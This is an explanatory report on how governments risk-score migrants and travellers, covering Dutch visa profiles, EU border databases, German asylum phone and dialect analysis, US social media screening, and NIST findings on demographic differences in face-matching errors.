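# Risk scoring of migrants from border databases: data, methods, racial bias and legal limits

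## What border risk scoring is and where it is used

Border risk scoring gives a traveller, a migrant or an application a number, colour or track, called a risk score, to show how much scrutiny officials should apply. Officials use the score for triage, which means sorting cases into faster or slower, or lighter or heavier, handling. The software can be simple. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) counts fairly simple programs as well as advanced artificial intelligence among the tools that help to decide about people at borders.

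### One application, from form to decision

Ama, a hypothetical applicant, is a 31-year-old unmarried bookkeeper in Accra with a Ghanaian passport. She wants to spend three weeks with her sister in Rotterdam, so she needs a short-stay visa for the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that have largely dropped checks at the borders between them. The Dutch foreign ministry described what happens to such an application in *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* ("information-supported decision-making", 2023).

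Ama hands her form to an outside company that collects applications for the Dutch authorities, and the form goes into the ministry's visa system. That system sends the data to a separate analysis database, which runs two comparisons. The first looks for records about Ama, her sponsor (her sister) or an employer. These records come from earlier visa applications and from four other Dutch bodies: the immigration service, the agency that organises departures, the military border police and the labour inspectorate. They can show a past asylum claim, forged papers or an overstay (remaining in a country beyond the permitted period). The second compares her form with profiles. A profile is a combination of traits, such as nationality, age group and purpose of travel, to which the ministry assigns a risk level. A match with a record or a profile is called a hit.

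Suppose that no record mentions Ama or her sister, but Ama matches a profile of unmarried Ghanaians on family visits. The database turns this hit into a score, which determines whether she gets the fast, regular or intensive track. She gets the intensive track. A record about Ama herself would have counted for more than the profile. The visa officer sees the track and a brief description of the hit, but cannot access the underlying records and profiles.

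The officer then decides how to proceed. She might call Ama for an interview or ask for proof of her job before granting or refusing the visa. A refusal must rest on a ground in the EU Visa Code, the common rulebook for short-stay visas, and the track an application was assigned to is not one of them. The ministry adds that heavier handling can work in an applicant's favour, since an officer who asks for a missing document may grant a visa that she would otherwise have refused. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who examined the system with the Dutch newspaper NRC, is more critical. It says that applicants with a high score move to the intensive track automatically and can then face extensive investigation and delay.

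### The four points at which governments score people

Ama has encountered only the scoring done when someone applies for a visa. The Dutch do this, and Britain's Home Office also had a "streaming" tool for visa applications. A 2021 EU regulation allows risk indicators in the Visa Information System, the shared European database of short-stay visas. A risk indicator is a trait or combination of traits that a screening rule treats as a sign of risk.

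People whose nationality exempts them from a visa can be scored when they apply for a travel authorisation. Ama's cousin Kofi, who was born in Toronto and travels on a Canadian passport, would have to pay €20 and fill in an online form under the planned European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Software would check his answers to questions about education, occupation, criminal convictions and stays in war zones against screening rules and a watchlist. The European Commission had planned to start ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026 but withdrew that date without setting another, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* and Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). In mid-October, Rowland (2026) still had no launch date to report in *ETIAS* and thought a start in 2026 unlikely.

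For flights into the Schengen area, airlines send booking and check-in data to a national Passenger Information Unit before the flight closes. The unit screens every passenger, including EU citizens, against watchlists and profiles. On arrival, both cousins go through the Entry/Exit System, a database of short stays by non-EU nationals, which may last up to 90 days in any 180. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) confirms that the system became fully operational on 10 April 2026 at all the EU's external border crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland, after a gradual roll-out that began in October 2025. It replaces the passport stamp with a digital file of passport details, biometric data (a facial image and fingerprints) and each entry and exit. The Commission says the system is meant to speed up checks,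 make border work more efficient, give border and law enforcement authorities better information, and prevent irregular migration.

The EES is running, but with gaps in its biometric checks. Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, reported that border posts could suspend these checks when queues grew too long, and that the formal grace period ended on 6 September 2026. But Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, found that officials had informally let nine countries put off full checks with no end date.

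The Entry/Exit System matters for risk scoring because of what it records, though it does not itself produce a score. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System* reproduces a statement in which the Commission promises systematic detection of overstayers. Overstaying is one of the main things that a visa score is supposed to predict.

Scoring can continue in enforcement inside the country. *As Governments Build Advanced Surveillance Systems to Push Borders Out*, an article from around 2020 in Migration Information Source, describes a program that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants, used to generate recommendations on whether to detain or release someone. A false alarm is more serious here than in a visa office, because it could lead to detention, whereas Ama's intensive track may mean an interview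 and some weeks of waiting.

| System | People it covers | Data that go in | What comes out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Entry/Exit System | Non-EU nationals on short stays | Passport details, facial image, fingerprints, entries and exits | A record of each stay, which reveals overstays; no risk score | In use: phased in from October 2025, fully operational since April 2026; nine countries have extra time for full biometric checks |
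| EU: ETIAS | Non-EU nationals who need no visa | Online form, watchlist, screening rules | Authorisation, refusal or further checks | Not in use; no launch date |
| EU: air passenger screening | All air passengers entering the Schengen area | Booking and check-in data | Hits against watchlists and profiles | In use in 2024, according to Yang and colleagues |
| Netherlands: information-supported decision-making | Short-stay visa applicants | Application form, data on sponsor and employer, migration records, profiles | Fast, regular or intensive track | In use |
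| Britain: visa streaming tool | Applicants for visit visas and for entry to settle | Home Office declined to explain its method in 2019 | A risk stream for each application | Home Office stopped using it in August 2020 |
| Canada: Scenario Based Targeting | Air passengers | Passenger data | A level of risk | In use around 2020; later status unclear |
| US: Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA) | Travellers from visa-waiver countries | Application and electronic passport data | Authorisation or refusal | In use |
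| US: Risk Classification Assessment | Migrants whom ICE may detain | Details of the person's case | A recommendation on detention | In use around 2020; later status unclear |

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists its visa algorithm as "in use" in the national Algorithm Register, a public website on which Dutch authorities describe the algorithms they use. The ministry last changed this entry on 23 February 2026. Its fuller register entry, *Information Supported Decision*, gives the starting date as 2017, but Lighthouse Reports found that the ministry had been scoring applicants since 2015.

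### How a score can be wrong

An example with invented numbers illustrates the basic error terms. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a visa, and 200 of them would overstay if they got one. The base rate, meaning how common the predicted event is in the whole group, is then 2%. A screening rule flags 80% of the future overstayers, or 160 people. The 40 it misses are false negatives, meaning people who are a risk but are not flagged. The rule also flags 10% of the 9,800 applicants who would leave on time. These 980 people are false positives, because they are flagged but are not a risk.

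Precision is the share of flagged people who really are a risk:

precision = 160 / (160 + 980) = 14%

About six out of seven flagged applicants would have gone home on time, mainly because the base rate is low. If the same rule, which flags 80% of future overstayers and 10% of everyone else, were applied to a group in which 2,000 of the 10,000 would overstay, it would flag 1,600 future overstayers and 800 others, and its precision would rise to 67%. Readers can therefore learn very little about the people a tool flags from the claim that it "catches 80%", unless they also know the base rate and the rate of false alarms.

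Border agencies often look for rare events. Wahl (2026), in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*, cites Commission figures of more than 45 million recorded crossings and over 24,000 refusals by 30 March 2026, or roughly one refusal for every 1,900 crossings. This ratio gives only a rough idea of the scale, because the crossings include exits and a refusal is an official's decision, which may be mistaken.

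The example's invented numbers also require knowing who would have overstayed. In practice, an agency can observe this only for people it admits. If the officer refuses Ama, nobody will find out whether she would have gone back to Accra in time, and if she was a false positive, the error will not appear in any statistic.

### Race, ethnicity, nationality and citizenship

Arguments about bias in these systems often depend on the differences between race, ethnicity, nationality and citizenship, which people mix up in everyday speech. Race is a social category that people assign to one another by appearance and ancestry. Ethnicity refers to shared descent, language, religion or culture. Nationality is the legal tie between a person and a state, usually proven with a passport. Citizenship is full legal membership of a state, with rights such as the vote. Officials mostly use "nationality" and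 "citizenship" interchangeably, but some countries distinguish them. For example, most people born in American Samoa are nationals of the United States but not citizens.

Nationality and race overlap a good deal, but they are not the same thing. Ama and Kofi have the same grandparents and, we can assume, the same ethnicity, but she needs a visa and he does not because their nationalities differ. A profile for Ghanaians would cover both Ama and a neighbour from Accra's long-established Lebanese community, who shares her nationality but not her ethnicity.

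Official data usually records nationality or citizenship but not race or ethnicity. The most obvious reason is that border law relies on nationality, which determines who needs a visa and can be read off a passport. Passports do not normally state a race, no condition for a Schengen visa depends on race, and European data protection law restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken lists seven traits from which it may build a profile (purpose of travel, nationality, age group, sex, place of application, marital status and occupation) and notes that race and ethnicity are not among them.

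That correctly describes the data fields, but it does not settle whether nationality or place of application serves as a proxy for race, meaning a different trait that is correlated with it. Lighthouse Reports found that the ministry's own data protection officer, who checks that its use of data is legal, had warned of possible ethnic discrimination in a system with no field for ethnicity. The missing field also makes such a warning hard to test, since nobody can simply count how many Black and white applicants ended up in each track.

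### Why governments score, and the main objection

Governments' most practical reason for risk scoring is the volume of applications. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs handled about 530,000 visa applications a year in the three years before April 2022, according to DutchNews.nl's *Foreign affairs ministry fined for visa application privacy failings* (2022). That is about 2,000 per working day. The ministry argues in its register entry that officers cannot look up all the relevant information by hand, and that advice on handling applications lets them spend their time on the files that need it. Most applications go into the fast track, so on this account scoring mainly helps ordinary tourists and relatives get through quickly.

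The ministry also cites consistency and security. Two officers may judge the same file differently, and the ministry considers handling more objective when data support the officer's own judgement. It also wants to prevent threats to public order, and the Commission makes a similar argument for giving police access to the Entry/Exit System.

Critics object that scoring treats whole groups as suspect. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines risk profiling as an assessment of how likely individuals or groups are to break a law or rule, and criticises it for singling people out mainly on group probabilities, without concrete signs in their own behaviour. Ama's behaviour gives no such sign; she only resembles earlier applicants in three respects. This kind of reasoning was in use before the software existed. Migration Information Source recounts a case identified by the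 French scholar Didier Bigo, in which women from one village in Côte d'Ivoire could not enter the EU because some emigrants from that village had faced prostitution charges ten years before. Amnesty wants states to ban risk profiling in migration altogether.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Amnesty agree that the ministry's profiles refer to large groups of people with similar applications. In its factsheet for applicants, *Information-supported decision-making* (2023), the ministry offers this as reassurance, since no profile is a verdict on a particular person. Amnesty objects to the profiles precisely because they refer to groups rather than individuals. The ministry answers that the same visa conditions apply to everyone and that the algorithm's advice is never a ground for refusal, and concludes that the impact on applicants is "minimal".

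## Data taken from phones and social media

Ama supplied her own data on a form, and her passport confirmed the most important parts. Many asylum seekers have no passport. In Germany, 74,089 of the 113,236 people who first applied for asylum in 2025 showed no passport, passport substitute or identity card, according to the federal government's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), an answer to questions from members of parliament. In these cases, the officer has the applicant's own account, perhaps a birth certificate, and very often a phone.

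A phone is attractive as evidence because it holds far more information than a form, and its owner wrote none of it for an immigration officer. This also makes the data hard to interpret, because people call relatives abroad, buy second-hand phones and write in languages they did not grow up with.

### How the German asylum office reads a phone

A German law of July 2017 requires asylum seekers without a valid passport to hand over, on request, any device that could help establish their identity and nationality. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021), a civil rights organisation, describes this duty in a data protection complaint. The BAMF, the federal asylum office, told staff in an internal instruction to read devices as early as possible, ideally at first registration, and to ask for cloud service login details.

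*Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023), a judgment of Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, describes how staff read data from the phone of an Afghan woman who applied for asylum in May 2019. She unlocked the phone when staff asked, and they connected it to a special computer while she was present. In less than an hour, the software copied the data, turned them into a report and stored the report in a "data vault". She then got her phone back.

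The German government gave more detail in a November 2023 answer to parliament, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. The software leaves out video and audio files but copies text messages, emails and pictures where the device allows it. It then compiles a much shorter report from this material. The right-hand column below gives an innocent reason why each item could mislead a caseworker.

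| Data on the phone | What the report shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and messages | The five most frequent countries for incoming and outgoing traffic | The applicant's family has fled to other countries |
| Text of messages | The languages used | The applicant writes to friends in a second language |
| Address book | The countries of the contacts, without names | Many contacts date from the journey |
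| Location data | Where the phone has been | Someone else owned or carried the phone |
| Browser data | Indications of origin | The applicant reads foreign news sites |
| App accounts | Account names, for example for Google apps | The name is a nickname or belongs to a previous owner |

The caseworker deciding the asylum claim has to request the report, and a fully qualified lawyer in the office decides whether to release it into the file. The caseworker cannot open the messages themselves. According to the German government, only individual administrators can access the raw data, for maintenance or to supply it to a court. The report can stay in the asylum file for up to ten years after the case is permanently closed.

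This procedure produces no risk score. An officer uses the report and can confront the applicant with discrepancies at the asylum interview, which can still be intimidating. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) describes Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker who had studied in Jordan and entered Germany on a Schengen visa. He says he showed his passport and Syrian identity card, but a caseworker took his phone anyway and returned it after about half an hour. Staff told him they only wanted to check whether he had really been in Jordan.

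If his account is right, the readout had two legal problems. Mahmoud had a passport, and the German provision covers identity and nationality, but his stay in Jordan concerned his route. Austrian law is broader and lets police copy an asylum seeker's data to work out which country is responsible for the claim if other evidence does not establish the route, according to the text published by JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database.

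Shared phones cause a further difficulty. *Urteil v. 02.03.2022* (2022), a ruling by the Bavarian administrative court VG Augsburg under the similar provision in residence law, concerned a Pakistani man whose phone the authorities wanted in order to identify his wife. The court held that they could demand a device only to identify the person who had to hand it over. If two people share a phone, the authorities must address the order to the person whose identity is in doubt and separately order the other to tolerate the search.

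### What the readouts found

The office generated 6,486 phone reports in 2022 and 9,625 in the first half of 2023. There is no minimum age, and the German government counted 609 devices belonging to minors in 2022 and 360 in the first half of 2023.

Most of the phone evaluations that caseworkers used did not help them. Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), a Berlin law firm acting for an asylum seeker, cites government figures showing that 73.2% of evaluations in the first half of 2023 produced nothing usable. About 2–3% contradicted the applicant's statements, and the remaining evaluations, roughly a quarter, supported them. The figures do not show how many of the contradictions turned out to be real deceptions.

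The firm, which is a party to a dispute, argues that the checks are entirely unsuitable. It points to old devices that the software cannot read, data sets that are too small, and how easily someone who wants to deceive the office can delete data or bring a new phone. The last point matters most for judging the 2–3%, because a low rate could mean either that few people lie or that those who do lie prepare their phones.

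The government defends the programme largely by pointing to the other usable results. It considers a confirmed identity as relevant to the asylum procedure as a refuted one, and the asylum office told Mrkaja that the readout gives people without papers a way to make their statements credible. This is a fair response to critics who count only the contradictions, since the report may help an Afghan whose phone shows years of calls to Kabul. But even with confirmations included, nearly three in four evaluations were useless, and the programme had cost €22 million by January 2025, not counting annual licence and support fees.

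The office has since sharply reduced the number of devices it reads, to 576 in 2025, fewer than one for every hundred first-time applicants without identity papers. Caseworkers requested 330 reports and evaluated 324. The German government says caseworkers now decide case by case whether a readout is worth the effort, and that the results are necessary in individual cases. It did not break down the results of the 324 reports, so there is no way to tell whether the more selective practice works better.

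### The 2023 ruling and the new law

The Afghan woman whose phone the office read in 2019 had no passport, but she had handed in a tazkira (an Afghan identity document), a marriage certificate and a certificate from the Afghan embassy in Athens. The office also checked official registers, and it could have asked the interpreter, who had noticed nothing unusual about her speech.

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld a Berlin court's finding that the office had acted unlawfully. The statute allowed an "evaluation" of a device only if milder means could not achieve the same purpose. The judges held that evaluation includes copying, temporary storage and the automatic production of a report, so the office must consider the alternatives before it asks for a password. They rejected the government's argument that copying the data was not yet an evaluation and that the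 office could therefore copy first and consider milder means later. They added that, as far as they could see, the office had never used the phone data to resolve any doubt about the woman's identity.

The ruling did not outlaw all phone readouts, and the judges did not decide whether they comply with European data protection law. In response, the office had a lawyer check the available papers before staff could ask for a password. An expired passport, an identity card or a driving licence would normally make a readout unnecessary, but a newspaper article naming the applicant would not. The government refused to treat the asylum interview as a less intrusive alternative, arguing that reading phones only afterwards would make second interviews necessary and prolong the procedure.

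Parliament then changed the statute, which since 27 February 2024 has distinguished between copying a device's data and evaluating it. The office may copy the data if the applicant has no valid passport or other suitable proof of identity, and the explicit requirement to try less intrusive means applies only to the evaluation. The law firm Jentsch Rechtsanwälte regards this as an attempt to get around the court. A spokesperson for the federal data protection commissioner told Mrkaja that blanket copying "in reserve", without a check on proportionality, is unlawful. By mid-2025 the commissioner was considering a formal warning over one earlier readout, for which less intrusive means had been available, but did not share the firm's view that the statute itself breaks data protection law.

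### Software that recognises dialects and names

The asylum office also uses software to infer applicants' origin from their speech. An applicant records a speech sample of about two minutes, usually when making the application. The program gives probabilities for five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and for Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. It labels anything else "other language" or "other dialect". These percentages describe how the applicant speaks and are not a risk score. The caseworker sees them in the file and can use them to prepare questions.

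The office used the tool 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. In those six months, 81% of results supported the applicant's stated origin. The German government warns that staff entered these results by hand and that their reliability is limited.

Error rates by language would show whether the software works less well for some groups than for others. The government published recognition rates only for the Arabic dialects as a group, which were about 80% in tests in 2017 and about 87% after retraining in 2023. It gave no separate rates for Iraqi or Maghrebi Arabic, and none for Dari or Farsi. It also rejected the term "error rate", saying that the result is only one clue among several.

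An 87% recognition rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the tool misreads 13% of truthful applicants and catches everyone who gives a false origin. If 19 out of 100 results contradict the applicant, about 12 of those 19 applicants told the truth and 7 gave a false origin. This calculation is rough because the 87% comes from tests on Arabic, while the 19% comes from daily use and includes Persian speakers. Still, it shows why a caseworker should not treat a contradiction as a probable lie.

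Even a perfect dialect classifier could not identify a nationality, because the same dialect can be spoken in several countries. Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, and the Arabic of eastern Syria resembles that of Iraq. The Afghan woman in the court case had lived in Iran for about ten years, long enough to affect her speech and her list of contacts. If serious doubts remain after the interview, the office can commission a separate language report from an expert, but it does not count how often it does.

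A second program estimates how common an Arabic name is in the applicant's stated country, using a database of around one billion names. In 2022, its results supported the applicant in 26% of cases, did not support the applicant in 25%, and gave no verifiable indication in the rest. About half of the results that pointed either way therefore went against the applicant, compared with 22% for the dialect tool in the same year. The two tools cover overlapping but different groups, so the rates need not match, but a gap this wide suggests that neither is a good measure of how many applicants lie. Outsiders cannot examine the name software because its developer's intellectual property rights keep the method secret.

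### Britain's seizure of phones from small-boat arrivals

Britain's Home Office took migrants' phones to gather intelligence about the smugglers who organised Channel crossings. From April to November 2020, immigration officers searched people who had crossed in small boats and seized every phone they found. The Home Office kept the phones for months, which left many people unable to reach their families or retrieve documents they needed for their asylum claims.

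Three asylum seekers challenged the practice. The Home Office first denied having a blanket policy, then conceded that it had had one and that it was unlawful. In March 2022 the High Court held in *R (HM, MA and KH) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that section 48 of the Immigration Act 2016, on which officers had relied, allowed them to search premises but not people. Officers had also told arrivals that refusing to reveal a PIN was a crime, although they had no legal power to demand one. The seizures and data extraction breached data protection law and the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

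Parliament has since supplied the missing legal basis. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 gives officers an express power to search irregular arrivals for devices, and to seize those devices, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a device holds information about people-smuggling offences. In the 2020 operation, the phones were used for intelligence work against smugglers. The judgment does not describe any risk score for the phones' owners.

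### How social media screening works

If Ama wants to visit New York after Rotterdam, the US visa form asks for the usernames she has used on a list of social media platforms during the past five years, but not for her passwords.

An official or a program then has to connect accounts with the right person, a step called account resolution. This is easy if Ama gives her usernames correctly, but much harder if the authority searches for accounts she has not listed, using her name, email address, phone number or photograph. Ama is the traditional Akan name for a girl born on a Saturday, so many Ghanaian women share it. If a search attaches another woman's posts to her application, the result can be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

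The next step is to find relevant posts. An officer can scroll through the account, software can search for keywords, or a trained model can classify posts as relevant or irrelevant. The German asylum office combines keyword search with a trained model, though it uses them on transcripts of asylum interviews, not on social media. According to the German government, the program first searches for terms from specialised dictionaries and extracts the passage around each one, normally the sentence itself and two sentences on either side. A language model that the office has adapted with about 50,000 anonymised excerpts then classifies whether the passage may describe something relevant to security, such as a serious crime that the applicant committed, suffered or witnessed.

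The caseworker sees the suspicious passages highlighted in colour and decides whether to report them. A central unit checks each report before anything goes to the security services, which is a sensible safeguard against false alarms. But the office does not record the model's error rate or how many of its reports began with a highlighted passage, so it cannot tell how much the software contributes or whether it works worse for applicants from some countries. The government notes that the system does not receive the applicant's sex or country of origin as data. As with the Dutch visa profiles, proxies can remain, because the text of an asylum interview mentions many places, names and events that reveal where someone comes from.

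In social media checks, the last step is usually an officer's judgement of a post. The officer may not understand the language or context, or may miss a joke. Other people's posts can also affect the decision. In 2019 US border officers turned away Ismail Ajjawi, a Palestinian student from Lebanon on his way to Harvard. He said that an officer had questioned him about political posts by his friends, and that he had written none himself. The authorities let him in about ten days later.

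### The US rules for visas and visa-free travel

The State Department has required social media usernames from almost all visa applicants since May 2019. Since June 2025, consular officers have also examined the entire online presence of student and exchange visitor applicants, who must set their profiles to "public". The department extended this review to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas, and to their dependants, from 15 December 2025. Consulates in India postponed many December interviews until March 2026 or later to make time for the reviews, leaving some workers stranded outside the United States.

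Screening can continue after a visa is issued. In August 2025 the State Department said it was continuously reviewing the more than 55 million foreigners who held valid US visas, looking for overstays, criminal activity and signs of support for terrorism. Axios had reported in March that the department was using AI to search the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation because of pro-Palestinian speech.

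Travellers from visa-waiver countries apply through ESTA, which has included an optional question about social media since December 2016. On 10 December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection proposed making the question mandatory and having it cover the past five years. When public comments closed on 9 February 2026, the question was still optional, and the change needed approval from the White House budget office. That office rejected an earlier plan in April 2021 because the Department of Homeland Security had not adequately shown that the information would be of practical use.

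In these visa reviews, social media mainly informs the officer who decides on the application. The one reported case of its use in a score comes from the news site 404 Media, which wrote in 2023 that ICE had used a search tool that examined online material and rated people from 1 to 100 by their relevance to an investigation. ICE had earlier wanted software to predict which visa holders would contribute to society or commit crimes, but it dropped the machine-learning requirement in 2018 after computer scientists objected that such software could not do this reliably.

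### Whether social media screening finds anything

The authorities argue that a visa is a privilege and that they would be negligent to ignore public statements of support for violence. Political pressure for systematic social media checks grew after the attack in San Bernardino in December 2015, in which a married couple killed 14 people. The wife had entered the United States on a fiancée visa, and early reports suggested that she had openly supported jihad online. The FBI's director later said that the couple had expressed this support in private messages, which a review of public posts would have missed.

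Official evaluations have given the practice little support. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined its pilot programmes in 2017 and found that they lacked criteria for measuring success. In one pilot, the immigration service had little confidence in an automated tool's matches between people and accounts. It concluded that the tool was not viable and that manual searches found accounts more effectively. According to documents that the Knight First Amendment Institute later obtained through a lawsuit, intelligence officials believed that the usernames collected from visa applicants had added little or nothing to screening. Disclosure might also deter dangerous applicants, who would not appear in such an evaluation, but deterrence is equally hard to demonstrate, and a determined applicant can leave an account off the form.

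Errors are also likely to affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. *Manifestations of Xenophobia in AI Systems* (Tomasev, Leader Maynard and Gabriel, 2022) noted that language software needed to improve for low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text to learn from, and warned that access to migrants' private accounts carried a serious risk of misuse. Language models have become much better since then, so these findings do not measure how tools perform in 2026, but they show that a test would have to cover dialects and low-resource languages. Ama might mix English, Twi and Ghanaian Pidgin in a single post, and a program's accuracy on standard English would be a very poor guide to how well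 it interpreted that post.

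## Fingerprint and face matching in very large databases

Governments collect fingerprints and facial images partly to avoid confusing people who share a name. Ama gave ten fingerprints and a photograph when she applied for her visa, and border officers will photograph Kofi and scan four of his fingers when he first enters the Schengen area. Biometric data identify people far more reliably than names do, but a match is still a statistical judgement, and mistakes become more likely as the database grows.

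### From a face or fingerprint to a similarity score

Matching software first reduces each image to a template, a set of numbers describing features that help to tell people apart. A fingerprint template usually lists minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, with their positions and directions. For a face, a neural network turns the photograph into a long list of numbers called a vector. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that the network has no built-in representation of any particular person and usually processes faces that were not in its training data. NIST tests face recognition software from developers around the world.

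The software then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. Fingerprint software roughly counts how many minutiae line up after it has shifted and rotated one print over the other. Face software often measures the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. Real face templates have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If Ama's visa photo gives (0.6, 0.8) and a new photo of her gives (0.8, 0.6), both vectors have length 1 and the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger's photo that gives (1, 0) scores 0.6 against the visa photo.

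The software decides whether two photos match by comparing their score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts Ama's two photos as a match and rejects the stranger's. Scores cannot be compared across products because each developer uses its own scale. Slides from NIST list a score of 0.41 from a 2025 algorithm as a strong match and 0.56 from a 2014 algorithm as a failed one.

A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two images of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but produces more false non-matches. Both are errors of identification, unlike the false positives in the earlier visa example, which were wrong predictions about what someone would do.

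### Checking one identity or searching a whole database

When Ama lands in Amsterdam, an officer can compare her fingerprints with those in her visa record. This one-to-one check tests only whether she is the person who received the visa. If the check fails because her finger is dry, she can try again. A false match would mainly help an impostor travelling on her passport.

The authorities can also search Ama's fingerprints against everyone else's to see whether she has applied under another name. The EU's shared biometric matching service extends these one-to-many searches across several databases. A false match is much more dangerous for Ama in these searches, since it could link her to a stranger's deportation order. Grother and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

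Some investigators set no threshold. Their software always returns a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, and a human reviewer chooses among them. If the person sought is not in the database, all 50 candidates are wrong. The outcome then depends on the reviewer, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often compare faces poorly, even without time pressure.

### How false matches add up

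Let f be the false match rate and N the number of records, and suppose that Ama is not in the database, so that any match is false. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others, all N avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

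1 − (1 − f)^N

The expected number of false matches is N × f. When this number is small, it also approximates the chance of at least one false match.

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to search very large databases. User manuals describe searches against 200 million images, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the government databases behind the app at more than 1.2 billion face images. The table compares these sizes with a watchlist of 1,000 people, assuming a false match rate of one in a billion, an invented and very strict figure.

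| Records searched | Chance of at least one false match | The same chance if f is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 200 million | 18% | 86% |
| 1.2 billion | 70% | More than 99.99% |

With the small watchlist, even a tenfold difference in false match rates between two groups hardly matters. With 200 million records, most people in the disadvantaged group get at least one false match, while most people in the other group get none. With 1.2 billion records, false matches are common in both groups, but a search produces an average of 12 in the disadvantaged group and 1.2 in the other.

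A threshold that works at a passport gate can be useless for a search. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, a search of 200 million records would produce about 6,000 false matches. An agency can raise the threshold to prevent this, but the search will then miss more people who are in the database.

The right-hand column probably overstates the disadvantage for a group that makes up a small part of the database. High false match rates arise mainly when software compares people who resemble each other, such as two West African women of the same age. Suppose 10 million of the 200 million records belong to people like Ama and have the tenfold rate, while the other 190 million have the ordinary rate. Her chance of at least one false match is about 25%, not 86%. The chance would be much higher in a database made up mostly of West African visa applicants.

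The formula also simplifies by treating comparisons as independent. Every comparison in a search uses the same new photo, so a blurred image may resemble many records at once, and a database may hold several photos of the same person. As a result, for a given average false match rate, fewer searches produce a false match than the formula predicts, but those that do tend to produce several.

Real search systems can also depart from the formula because of how they search. Some make N separate comparisons and sort the scores, but others skip many records or use the database itself to adjust the scores. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the institute's current page on differences between groups, warns that the formula does not apply to these other algorithms and that only separate search tests can measure their errors. The calculation is a useful warning about the effect of database size, but it cannot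 give the error rate of a particular system.

### What NIST found about sex, age and region of birth

In 2019 Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US police files, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the police photos had race recorded. For the others, the researchers used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable proxy for race.

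False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had higher rates than men, although this gap was smaller than the racial one. Children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. In the police photos, American Indians had the highest rates.

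Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asians, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that the gaps between groups depend partly on how developers train their software. NIST now similarly explains that an algorithm can give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from a group that is under-represented in its training photos. Because nearly all systems apply one threshold to everyone, more of these pairs pass it as false matches.

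Critics sometimes cite the wrong evidence for this problem. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) claims that face recognition is less accurate for darker skin, but cites a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. Grother and colleagues had already pointed out that such studies did not test face recognition. NIST's results would have supported the claim better.

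NIST now publishes results for each algorithm separately and last updated its tables on 5 March 2025. It compares good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. For each algorithm, the tables list the highest and lowest rates among groups formed from five regions, five age groups and both sexes, along with ratios such as the rate for East Africans divided by the rate for Eastern Europeans, where 1 means equal rates. Separate results are much more useful to a border agency than an industry average, since an agency normally runs only one algorithm.

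### Bad photos, worn fingers and children

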